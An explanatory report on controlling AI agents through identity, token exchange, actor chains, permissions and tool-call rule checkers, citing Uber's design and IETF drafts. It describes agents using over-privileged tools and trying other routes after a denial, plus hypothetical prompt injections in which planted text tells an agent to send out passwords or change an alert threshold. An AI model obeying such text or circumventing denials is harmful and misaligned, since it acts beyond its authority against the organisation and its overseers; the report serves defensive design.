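# Managing AI agents as IT systems: identity, containment, registries and token budgets in organisations

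## What does it mean to manage an AI agent as an IT system?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Organisations deploy agents to write software, check purchase requests, answer staff questions and prepare accounts. Managing an agent as an IT system means applying the controls that an organisation already uses for its employees' accounts and its software. The agent gets an identity and permissions, it runs in a confined environment, an inventory lists it, a budget limits its spending, and logs record its actions. These controls operate outside the model, limiting the effects of its choices without changing its training or judgement.

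### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a text prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

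The model only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email, so an organisation can add a check before the model's choice takes effect.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a short run in which a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures, and then requests to read auth.ts and its test file. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a one-line report and the loop ends. The developer specified none of these steps, and a different test result would have led to different ones. A larger request, such as restructuring the whole module, can take dozens of tool calls.

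A workflow agent does the same with business applications instead of files and commands. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists several that the company's own teams have built. One checks employees' requests for new software against the approved tools and policies, and files an IT ticket when needed. Another pulls figures every Friday, draws charts and shares a report.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work, includes a task in which an agent prepares for the arrival of a new analyst. The agent looks up the approved job opening, then searches the queue of human-resources (HR) cases for one already open on the same vacancy. It updates that case if it exists and creates one otherwise. It then emails a plan to the IT and hiring teams and routes the case to the IT service desk, which has a deadline for supplying access and a laptop. Like an employee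 doing this job, the agent needs permission to use the recruitment records, the case system and the mail server.

### How organisations manage people and programs

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of systems an organisation uses to establish who or what is acting and what they may access. A "principal" is anything these systems can identify and grant permissions to, whether a person, a program or an agent.

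A principal must pass two checks before it reaches a resource. Authentication proves who is acting, as when an employee types a password and confirms the login on a phone. Authorisation decides what that actor may do, as when the accounting system lets the employee enter invoices but not approve payments. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, applies both checks to agents. A service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organisation, at this time, and it cannot decide that without verifying who is acting.

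Least privilege means that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The agent that repairs auth.ts could read and change the files of one project and run its tests, but it would have no access to the customer database or to the servers that run the finished product. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't prevent mistakes made with permissions the task requires. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of 420 office tasks, gives the example of a request to find the head of a department, look up that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message. An agent that switches on the message for the wrong person uses the same permission it would need to do the task correctly. Pass rates on the benchmark ranged from 22.6% to 76.4% across 124 configurations.

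When an organisation hires someone, its HR software records the hire and triggers the creation of an account. The person's role determines their access, a manager is on record, and the account is closed when the person leaves. This description comes from *How to manage the employees that don't clock in* by McNeely, chief technology officer of Delinea, which sells identity software, but it is uncontroversial. Single sign-on lets staff use one login for many applications.

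A service account belongs to a program, such as one that backs up the sales database every night. The program does the same narrow job each time, so an administrator can list in advance which permissions it needs. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically create long-lived credentials for these accounts and embed them in configuration files, and the accounts keep standing permissions that nobody reviews. The same work cites surveys by the security vendor CyberArk that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical enterprise.

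Programs in the cloud can work without a stored password. The platform checks the program's environment and issues it a credential that may expire within minutes. Engineers call this a workload identity.

An agent can use any of these arrangements, which is part of the difficulty.

| | Staff account | Service account | Cloud program with workload identity | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it into being | HR records a hire | A developer or administrator sets up a program | The platform starts the program | A developer, an employee or a purchased product, often with no central record |
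| How it proves who it is | Password and second factor | Stored password or key | Short-lived credential | Any of these, or the login of the person who asked |
| What determines its next action | The person's judgement | Code | Code | The model's output, given everything it has read so far |
| What ends its access | HR records a departure | Often nothing automatic | The credential expires | Often nothing automatic |

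### Where agents do not fit

Workflows in traditional software are largely pre-programmed, while an agent can choose its sequence of actions at run time, based on the task and what it reads along the way, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. An administrator can inspect the backup program's code to see which tables it will open, but cannot predict in the same way which messages the agent will open in *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage an Outlook mailbox. That agent starts with descriptions of its tools and no information about what the mailbox holds, so the messages it opens depend on the results of its earlier searches. Whoever sets its permissions must either grant more than most runs will use or accept that some runs will get stuck. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,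 written for the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for actions that nobody can fully predict.

Agents also respond to refusals differently from conventional programs, which do whatever their code prescribes for an error, often stopping. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's harness denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is useful when a file is missing, but it also means that a security rule has to cover the other ways an agent could achieve the same result.

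Sources disagree about how much access controls must change to manage AI agents. South judges that existing authorisation standards work well for agents inside a single organisation, at least while the user is present. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), however, concludes that access management with fixed policies and human logins cannot handle agents' changing needs.

Agents are also harder to manage because they act for other people. Staff log in as themselves, and a backup program doesn't act for any particular employee. An agent may carry out requests from several people, so someone has to decide whose authority it uses. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder of an agent chooses, for each connected application, whether users sign in with their own accounts or the agent uses one shared connection for everybody.

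An agent can connect to an application through the user's own login or a shared connection, and both options have drawbacks. If the agent uses the user's login, the application may be unable to tell the employee's actions from the agent's. South calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where the agent acts for the user under its own identity. If the agent uses a shared connection, anyone who can use the agent can reach whatever the connection reaches. An agent in the workplace chat service Slack must use shared connections, and a builder who sets up such a connection with a personal account lets colleagues act through that account. OpenAI advises using a service account with narrow access. Even then, members of a chat channel may have different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports an agent shared among them.

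The chain of responsibility can grow even longer when agents start sub-agents and act across organisational boundaries. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that enterprises in finance, health care and IT already run agents that do both without continuous human supervision.

Finally, an agent can wrongly follow text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Agents are vulnerable to this because the loop puts their instructions and the material they work on in the same prompt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, the model receives the complete policy for its area of work as a message, together with the request and the tool descriptions, and the harness adds tool results as the run proceeds. Harnesses label these parts. In Codex, Bolin explains, each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should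 have. But the labels work only if the model follows them, and sometimes it doesn't.

Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where an attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's own input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. Suppose the test file in the auth.ts example came from an outside contributor and included a comment telling any AI tool to send the project's passwords to a certain address. The model could comply without anyone having stolen the agent's credentials. Authentication would succeed because the agent is who it claims to be, and authorisation would succeed if the agent has permission to read the project and use the network. Employees fall for fraudulent emails in much the same way, but a service account's code cannot mistake a comment for a new assignment, and the usual practices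 for managing service accounts rely on that.

Controls outside the model can still limit the harm. OpenAI lets builders restrict an agent's email tool to recipients at a single domain. That rule would block an attempt to email the passwords to an outside address. However, the planted text would reach the model, because these constraints do not filter the data an application returns.

### Where the approach came from

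The idea of managing agents as IT systems comes partly from enterprise practice. Security teams managed service accounts and machine credentials before agents arrived, and the industry now calls them all "non-human identities". McNeely extends that work to agents, advising organisations to discover and register them, give each a distinct identity and a responsible owner, and remove the idle ones.

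The other source of this approach is research on AI governance, which began from the needs of regulators and the public. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs at a time when agents still struggled with simple tasks. Their identifier could carry an "agent card" describing the underlying model, that agent's tools and permissions, and the people accountable for it. They thought real-time monitoring was best suited to catching violations of clear rules, such as tool limits or usage caps, and logs to working out afterwards what had happened. They also warned that a detailed record of what agents do may amount to a record of what their users do.

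Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, widened the proposal to include every technical system outside an agent that shapes its interactions with the world. They liken training a model to behave well to driver training, and this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. They propose giving an identifier to each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools, much as an operating system numbers each running program. The identifier can link the work of sub-agents to the agent that created them, which a login to a single service cannot do.

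Identifiers are useful only where other parties recognise them, and Chan, Wei and colleagues expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within one. A company can require identifiers on its own network, but nobody can require them across the open internet. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) therefore proposes a way to trace agents without universal registration. The investigator exposes the agent to distinctive marker text, and the AI vendor searches its records for that text.

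### The five controls

An organisation manages an AI agent as an IT system through five controls. Identity and permissions define who is acting, for whom, and what that actor may do. Containment limits what a running agent can reach, usually with a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts its files, processes and network addresses. An agent registry records which agents exist, what they are for and who owns them. A token budget caps how much model use a person, team, agent or task may consume, either in money or in tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill. Monitoring shows what an agent has done and whether someone should step in.

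Some of these are single settings in current products. Claude Code accepts a limit on turns, and a limit of two would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit. OpenAI gives administrators a record of each workspace agent's configuration and runs, and lets them suspend the agent.

The controls depend on one another, and most of them depend on identity. If an agent works under an employee's login, the log shows only the employee's name, and an administrator can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee too.

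## How does an agent get an identity of its own and act on a person's behalf?

The quickest way to give an agent access to a system is to hand it an existing credential. A developer who starts a coding agent in her terminal has usually already logged in to the code repository and the cloud account, so the agent's commands run under her name. For an agent that runs unattended, she can create an API key, a long string that a service accepts in place of a password, and paste it into the agent's configuration.

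### What the shortcuts cost

An agent that uses an employee's login impersonates that employee. If a developer's agent deletes a table from the production database, the database log contains her name, just as it would if she had deleted the table herself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one access token for another, notes that an organisation can limit impersonation in scope or time, so the agent need not get all of the employee's rights. But an agent running in her terminal can generally reach whatever her session can, including systems unrelated to its task.

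An API key keeps the employee's name out of the log but is easier to lose control of. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the key doesn't identify who that is. Keys also tend to stay in use for a long time because replacing them is awkward. If three reporting agents share a key and it turns up in a log file that outsiders can read, the service cannot tell an agent's request from a thief's. Cancelling the key stops all three agents until someone has updated each configuration.

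Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to credentials. The harness can attach a credential after the model has chosen an action, so the model doesn't need one. If a key is in the prompt or in a file the agent can open, an attacker's planted text may get the model to print it.

At Uber, agents called internal systems under generic service identities. The engineers who later redesigned this arrangement were mainly worried about attribution. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an on-call engineer who asks an agent to handle an alert. An investigation agent finds that the system is healthy and the alert's threshold is wrong. It passes the job to a monitoring agent, which proposes a code change to correct the threshold. The proposal carries the monitoring agent's name, and nobody reading it can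 trace it to the engineer who made the request. After an incident, investigators would have to combine partial logs from several systems.

### Giving the program a name

Workload identity removes the stored secret that someone might find. Kasselman and colleagues base it on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which they describe as widely deployed and mature. SPIFFE gives each program a name that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://example.com/oncall. SPIRE, software that Uber uses, issues the matching credentials.

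When a program starts, the issuing software collects facts about it from the platform, such as where it is running, how it is configured and whether its code matches an approved build. If these facts satisfy the organisation's rules, the software issues a new pair of cryptographic keys and a credential containing the SPIFFE name and an expiry time. The private key stays with the program, and others use the public key to check what the program signs. The software issues a new credential before the old one expires, and a copy found in last month's backup will already have expired.

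The program can then prove its identity whenever it connects to another program. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, whereas in ordinary web browsing only the website does. This works well when two programs connect directly, but many company networks place proxies and load balancers between them. These end one encrypted connection and open another, so the original caller's identity can get lost. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe signed proofs that are sent inside the request.

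All of this existed before AI agents, which is the draft's point. According to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman told a working group in June that AI is software, so nobody is starting from scratch, and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols. The draft's six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell products based on the existing standards and so have a commercial interest in this position. Still, Uber's engineers built on many of the same parts for the company's own use.

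A SPIFFE credential identifies a program, and one program may host several agents, so the credential may not show which agent is acting. It also contains no information about the person the agent is working for.

### Acting for a person

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one application use data held by another. Kasselman and colleagues apply it to agents. The agent sends the user's browser to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens. The user logs in there and approves the access the agent has asked for. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, using its workload credential to prove its own identity. The token's `sub` (subject) field names the user and its `client_id` field names the agent. The agent never handles the user's password. An agent that runs on a schedule, with no user behind it, can request a token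 in its own name.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a short list of named fields, called claims, with the issuer's digital signature. A service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, and altering any field makes the check fail.

Suppose the agent now needs help from a second program, which in turn needs data from a third. The second program could simply pass on the access token it received. Kasselman and colleagues warn tools against doing this, because it makes theft more likely and lets a thief move from one system to the next. Token exchange gives the second program a way to obtain a new access token for the next call. It sends the authorisation server a request, and the server replies with these fields:

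| Field | Who supplies it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Requesting program | Credential identifying the person behind the request |
| `actor_token` | Requesting program (optional) | Credential identifying the agent that will act |
| `audience` | Requesting program (optional) | The service that will receive the new access token |
| `scope` | Requesting program (optional) | The permissions it wants |
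| `access_token` | Authorisation server | The new access token |
| `expires_in` | Authorisation server (recommended) | Its lifetime in seconds |

If the request includes no `actor_token`, the new access token can identify only the person, and the result is impersonation. Delegation, which South recommends for agents, needs both identities. For a log service that an investigation agent calls on an engineer's behalf, the contents of a delegated access token might look like this:

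```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://logs.example.com",
  "exp": 1790000060,
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "investigation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "oncall-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The `aud` field names the audience, so any other service should refuse this access token. The outer `act` (actor) claim names the agent now acting, and the nested `act` claim names the agent that acted before it. Access tokens can expire very quickly, after 60 seconds in one example by Jones and colleagues.

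The authorisation server also has to decide whether this agent may act for this person. The person's own credential can include a `may_act` claim, which names the party allowed to act for them. The server can also require the requesting program to authenticate itself. Jones and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to require this, but they warn that without it, anyone holding a stolen access token can exchange it for others.

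Each exchange is a one-time event that does not tie the new access token to the old one, so cancelling the engineer's original credential does not automatically cancel the access tokens that agents have already obtained with it. Those tokens may keep working until they expire.

### Making a stolen access token useless

An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds one in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction with a different amount. A narrow audience and a short lifetime reduce what the attacker can do with the token. Proof of possession adds further protection by requiring the caller to show that it holds a private key, which is never sent with the token.

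*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), another IETF draft, sets out the procedure using a method called DPoP. The agent generates a key pair. When it requests a credential, it attaches a small proof, signed with the private key, that states the type of request and the address it is sent to. The server checks the proof, computes a fingerprint of the public key and writes it into the credential it issues. When the agent presents that credential, it must attach a new proof. The recipient computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the one in the credential. It must refuse the request if the fingerprints differ or the proof is missing.

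A thief who has copied only the credential cannot produce the proof. Copying an old proof as well doesn't help much, because each proof applies to only one address. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar kind of proof that also carries an expiry time and a unique number, which lets a recipient detect reuse.

A server might ignore the proof and issue an ordinary credential without any warning, so Parecki and colleagues advise that the requesting program check the credential for the fingerprint. More seriously, an attacker who takes over the running program can use its private key. An agent that follows planted text can also misuse the key, because its own harness will sign the request.

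### Uber's system, hop by hop

Uber combines workload identity with a customised form of token exchange. A registry records which agent may run in which workload. A token service, the only system allowed to issue access tokens to agents, checks that registry. Agents reach Uber's internal systems through a gateway, which they connect to using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data.

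The on-call example shows how these work together. The access tokens below are simplified, with illustrative names, clock times and five-minute lifetimes. Mathew and colleagues say only that real lifetimes are "in the order of minutes".

The engineer, user1, opens a session with the on-call agent under her own staff identity:

```json
{
  "issuer": "staff-login",
  "subject": "user1",
  "audience": "oncall-agent",
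  "expires": "10:05"
}
```

The on-call agent decides to call the investigation agent but cannot reuse the engineer's credential. Its software fetches a SPIFFE credential from SPIRE that proves the program is running in Workload-1. It sends the token service this credential, the engineer's context, its own agent name and the intended destination. The token service checks the registry to confirm that the on-call agent may run in Workload-1. Without that check, any program with a valid workload credential could claim to be any agent. The check presumably cannot distinguish two agents that share a workload, since both would present the same workload credential and the registry would allow both names.

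The token service then issues an access token for one destination:

```json
{
  "issuer": "token-service",
  "audience": "investigation-agent",
  "issued": "10:01",
  "expires": "10:06",
  "agent_id": "oncall-agent",
  "act_chain": ["user1", "oncall-agent"]
}
```

The investigation agent, which runs in Workload-2, verifies the signature and confirms that it is the intended audience. To read the logs it has to go through the gateway. It therefore makes an exchange of its own, presenting its workload credential and the access token it has just received, and gets this:

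```json
{
  "issuer": "token-service",
  "audience": "mcp-gateway",
  "issued": "10:02",
  "expires": "10:07",
  "agent_id": "investigation-agent",
  "act_chain": ["user1", "oncall-agent", "investigation-agent"]
}
```

The last field holds the actor chain, a list of every person and agent the request has passed through. The gateway verifies the access token, applies its rules about who may use which tool, and forwards the request to the system that holds the logs. If the monitoring agent had then proposed a new alert threshold, the chain would have linked the proposal back to the engineer.

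An attacker who copied the on-call agent's access token could not use it at the gateway or at a database, because the token's audience is the investigation agent. The attacker could still present it to the investigation agent until 10:06. Mathew and colleagues rely on short lifetimes and single destinations, and do not describe binding these access tokens to a key.

The chain is complete only if every agent's software passes it along. Uber considered putting a proxy between its agents to handle the exchanges, but a proxy alone was not enough, because the record of who started a session and what has happened since is created inside the agent's application. Its engineers put the code into the software kit that teams use to build agents, and wrote a standard client that performs the exchange and extends the chain whenever one agent calls another. Uber is still moving agents that predate the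 system over in phases, and a call between two of them may drop the engineer's name.

Mathew and colleagues report that thousands of internal agents have adopted the system. The 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 of 100 exchanges finish, stays below 40 milliseconds. Their graph covers 30 March to 2 April, with most values under 10 milliseconds and occasional spikes towards 40. Fifty exchanges at 40 milliseconds each would add two seconds to a task, which is little compared with the time a model takes to choose 50 actions. These are Uber's own figures, from its own network and load, and InfoQ's news report *AI Agent Identity and Permission Challenges* repeats them as Uber's claims. Mathew and colleagues don't give Uber's total number of agents, so the count doesn't show what share the system covers.

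### Whether earlier agents in the chain may count

Uber's design goes beyond the standard that inspired it. That standard, by Jones and colleagues, requires a service that decides on access to consider only the access token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". In the on-call example, a service that follows the standard could consider the investigation agent and, if she is the access token's subject, the engineer, but it would have to ignore the on-call agent between them.

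Mathew and colleagues want access decisions to take the whole chain into account. The specific policy they describe, however, considers the person who started the request and the agent now acting, and the standard can accommodate both. The conflict arises when an organisation writes a rule about an agent in the middle, such as one that refuses payroll data to any request that has passed through an experimental agent. Uber's access tokens contain the information such a rule would need, but Mathew and colleagues give no example of one in use.

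Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, argue that organisations need access rules that take account of every agent in a chain. In their example, a user's request passes through an orchestrating agent, a planning agent and a tool agent to a data service. Under the existing standard, the data service can assess only the tool agent, so it cannot require that the orchestrator be one the company trusts. Prasad and colleagues concede that this limit suited web services, where chains had one or two hops. They propose a new token claim, `actor_chain`, that lists every actor in order and that services may use in access decisions.

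The proposal comes in two versions. In the simpler one, the authorisation server checks each agent as it joins the chain, adds it to the list and signs the whole access token. In the stronger one, each agent also signs the history up to its own entry. It does so with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. Write *e*₀, *e*₁, *e*₂ for the entries in the chain and *H* for the hash function. Then

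*d*₀ = *H*(*e*₀), and *d*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *d*ₙ₋₁) for each later entry.

Agent *n* signs *d*ₙ with its private key. If someone removes the planning agent from the list or swaps it for another, every later hash comes out differently and the later signatures no longer match. (The worked example in the same February draft computes the hashes in a slightly different way, so this was an early text.)

An authorisation server normally signs the access token as a whole, so tampering with a nested claim would break the signature. Prasad and colleagues therefore overstate one part of the problem when they write that any intermediary could insert, remove or reorder earlier actors in the existing nested format without detection, although this is true of an unsigned list. Their own simpler version relies on the same signature. It adds permission to use the earlier names, in a format that is easier to search.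 The separate signatures add security where a request crosses several authorisation servers, or where the recipient doesn't want to rely on a single one.

It is also unclear how much a verified chain would help against prompt injection, which Prasad and colleagues give as a main reason for the proposal. A manipulated orchestrator would still sign with the correct key and satisfy a rule that requires a trusted orchestrator. A chain-based rule can catch the manipulation if it produces an unusual route, such as a marketing planning agent calling payroll, but not if the harmful request follows the usual route.

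A chain that every service can read also reveals to each of them which agents a company runs and who uses them. Prasad and colleagues address this with selective disclosure, in which the authorisation server replaces some names with hashes and reveals the names only to chosen recipients. The other services then cannot apply rules about an agent whose name is hidden from them.

### The drafts and where they stand

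The IETF has no finished standard yet for how services should treat a chain of agents. The documents under discussion are Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months unless someone replaces them, and many Internet-Drafts never become standards.

The working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with the lower layer, where programs identify and authenticate themselves across platforms. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts in June 2026, none yet a published standard. According to the IETF notes, the most advanced draft, on current practices, had reached area director review by the July meeting.

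By September 2026, the same group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has since replaced it, according to the draft's status page. The group will develop the text, but adoption doesn't mean that it has agreed on the contents. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues identify the user and the agent in each access token and ask that operators be able to reconstruct the full sequence of calls afterwards. They define no new protocol, which leaves open how services should weigh the agents in between.

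A draft by Parecki and colleagues addresses the case where an agent needs data from another company's application. At present, the user approves a direct connection between the two applications, and the employer cannot see that connection through its login system. Under the draft, the agent's application sends proof of the user's login to the employer's identity provider, the system that runs single sign-on. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows the connection and, if so, issues a signed grant addressed to the other application's authorisation server. That server decides under its own rules whether to accept the grant and, if it does, issues an access token. The user sees no approval screen, and the employer can manage the connection centrally.

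This draft does not close the gap in the chain either. A requester may include an `actor_token`, but Parecki and colleagues leave its treatment to future extensions. They warn that such an extension could let a program pair a valid credential for a user with an unrelated one for an agent, and so obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. The draft belongs to the IETF's OAuth working group, and its May version expires on 22 November 2026. In a message accompanying that version, Parecki (2026) mentioned feedback from several implementers building parts of the specification.

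The proposals that deal directly with chains are less advanced. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 1 November, proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of credential. In June, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) replaced the two earlier versions of *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* with six profiles that differ, among other things, in how much of the chain a recipient may see. The IETF slides for the WIMSE meeting in July listed, as proposed new work, another scheme for recording delegation at each hop. An organisation that wants to use the whole chain today has to define its own format, as Uber did, and other companies' services won't be able to read it.

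### Buying identity instead of building it

Few organisations can build their own token service, and identity vendors such as Okta-owned Auth0 now offer agent access as an extension of the login systems they already sell. InfoQ reports that Cameron Pavey starts an Auth0 article from the problem that agents don't fit the usual user and service accounts.

Auth0's recommended design has the identity provider issue short-lived access tokens to the software that runs the agent, each limited to a task. Permissions correspond to particular capabilities, several layers of the system enforce them, and a person must approve certain actions. Uber's system also keeps access short-lived and narrow, but its engineers put most of their effort into preserving the record as one agent calls another, while Auth0 concentrates on limiting what an agent can access for each task. A company with a single agent that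 answers questions about holiday allowances would get most of the benefit from Auth0's approach, since a record of calls between agents starts to matter only when agents delegate to each other.

### What a valid identity proves

Valid credentials and actor chains do not stop prompt injection. Suppose the investigation agent follows an instruction, planted in a log entry, to raise the alert threshold on the payments system. The chain will correctly name the engineer who started the session and the agent that made the request, so the engineer's name will be on a change she never asked for.

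The chain would still let investigators see within minutes which agents had handled the request and in whose session, whereas Uber's earlier logs might have shown only the name of a service. To find out why the agent asked for the change, they would also need a record of what it had read.

Better credentials could narrow the gap a little. Mathew and colleagues designed their format so that they can add a session's identity or the intent behind a request. An access token might then include the engineer's original instruction, "find out why this alert fired". A person or program would have to judge whether a new threshold for the payments alert serves that instruction. Kasselman and colleagues likewise expect somebody to translate an agent's task into the permissions it needs before it requests access, but they leave that translation outside the scope of their draft.

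The name in the credential also stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes. Uber's access tokens include the agent's identifier, the people and agents before it and the relevant times, but not the model version. If developers switch the on-call agent to a model that misreads alerts more often, its access tokens won't show the change.

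## How is it decided what an agent may do?

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compile a quarterly report from approved sales records, have another agent review it, and send it to Alice, the company's contact at a partner firm. The employee has stated a goal, and the agent will choose the steps. The agent has its own identity, and its access token shows that it acts for this employee, but these don't determine which records it may open or whether it may send this version of the report to Alice.

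Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, work through a similar task in their survey of the research. On their analysis, the report needs a separate decision at each of these points:

| Step | Decision | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales records | May the agent open these records for this task? | Whether it may pass them on |
| Analyse them, perhaps with a hosted service | May the records go to that service? | Whether the results may leave the company |
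| Hand the draft to the review agent | May that agent see the draft, and what else may it do? | Whether it may open the source records |
| Look up Alice's address | Which source may settle who the recipient is? | Whether anyone may add a recipient |
| Send the report | May this content go to this address, and has the reviewer approved it? | Whether a later version may go too |
| Send it again after an error | Does the approval still hold, and did the first message arrive? | Whether a third attempt is safe |

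Least privilege therefore applies to more than the list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which permissions can be restricted. For the report, the agent would see no payment tool (tool inventory), could not send mail until the review was complete (invocation), and could send mail only to Alice (argument). A record search would return sales totals without customers' names (data), and the review agent could read the draft but not send it (delegation).

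### Different routes need different permissions

The agent could process the approved records on the company's own machines, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and upload it to a hosted analysis service. Either plan might produce a good report. The upload plan may need every permission it includes, so an administrator who checks only for that need would grant them all.

Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan. Write *Π*(*g*) for the plans that achieve goal *g* well enough, *A*(*π*) for the permissions that plan *π* needs, and *G* for the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for

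a plan *π* in *Π*(*g*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*.

If no plan fits the agent's existing permissions, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask the employee what she wants. Sometimes there is no clear way to rank the plans. For example, one may need a sensitive local file and another an upload to an outside company, and only the organisation can say which it objects to more.

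Models don't reliably choose tools with fewer privileges on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have sufficed. The "skills" agents use, which are reusable bundles of instructions and code, can also overreach. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of them and found that 6,590 (just under 10%) took actions beyond what the user's task required.

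Telling a model to be stricter about permissions may not help much. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models, asked to work out which permissions a task needed, left out some necessary ones and granted sensitive ones that were unnecessary. A stricter setting would reduce the unnecessary grants but probably make the models leave out more of the permissions the task needs.

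### Permissions written into the credential

The oldest way to limit an agent is through its access token. An OAuth scope is a short label, such as "read files" or "send mail", that the user approves in advance. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed. As a partial remedy, the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more as the task requires, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

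Coarse labels also lose information. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user allows one summary to go to Alice, and the organisation's policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that says only "send mail". The mail server validates the credential and would deliver the summary to Bob, or something else to Alice, even though every component has worked as designed.

They state what a correct system must satisfy:

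*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and *E* gives everything those checks would let through. The function *α* translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. "Mail to Bob" appears on the left but not on the right, so the condition fails. A system that blocks too much would satisfy the condition, but it would also prevent useful work.

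Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, replace the label with a structured description. For the report, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "send_report",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient": "alice@partner.example",
    "document": "q3-summary-v4"
  }]
}
```

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the identity of agents, presents this extension as a response to static, coarse scopes. It also describes transaction tokens, a specification still in development. These tokens would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls, so that permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another. They would complement the token exchange described earlier. For example, the review agent could receive proof that it is working on this report for this employee, without the right to send the report.

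Neither format helps unless something enforces the details. If the mail server recognises only the permission "send mail", another component has to check the recipient before the request reaches the server.

Ibrahim and Li propose moving the decision out of the token. Their system keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom and under what conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds. It checks this graph whenever an agent makes a request. Existing company rules still apply, so an agent could inherit an employee's access to proposals but not to budgets.

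### Rules on each tool call

The harness can make such a check, since it executes every call the model requests. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a rule checker between the agent and its tools. Rules for the report might read, in simplified notation:

```
allow search_records when quarter == "Q3" and status == "approved"
allow find_contact   when company == "Partner Ltd"
allow send_email     when to ends with "@partner.example"
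```

When the model requests a tool call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool. It applies any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks a call that matches no rule. If a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. The checker contains no language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision, however persuasive the text that led to it.

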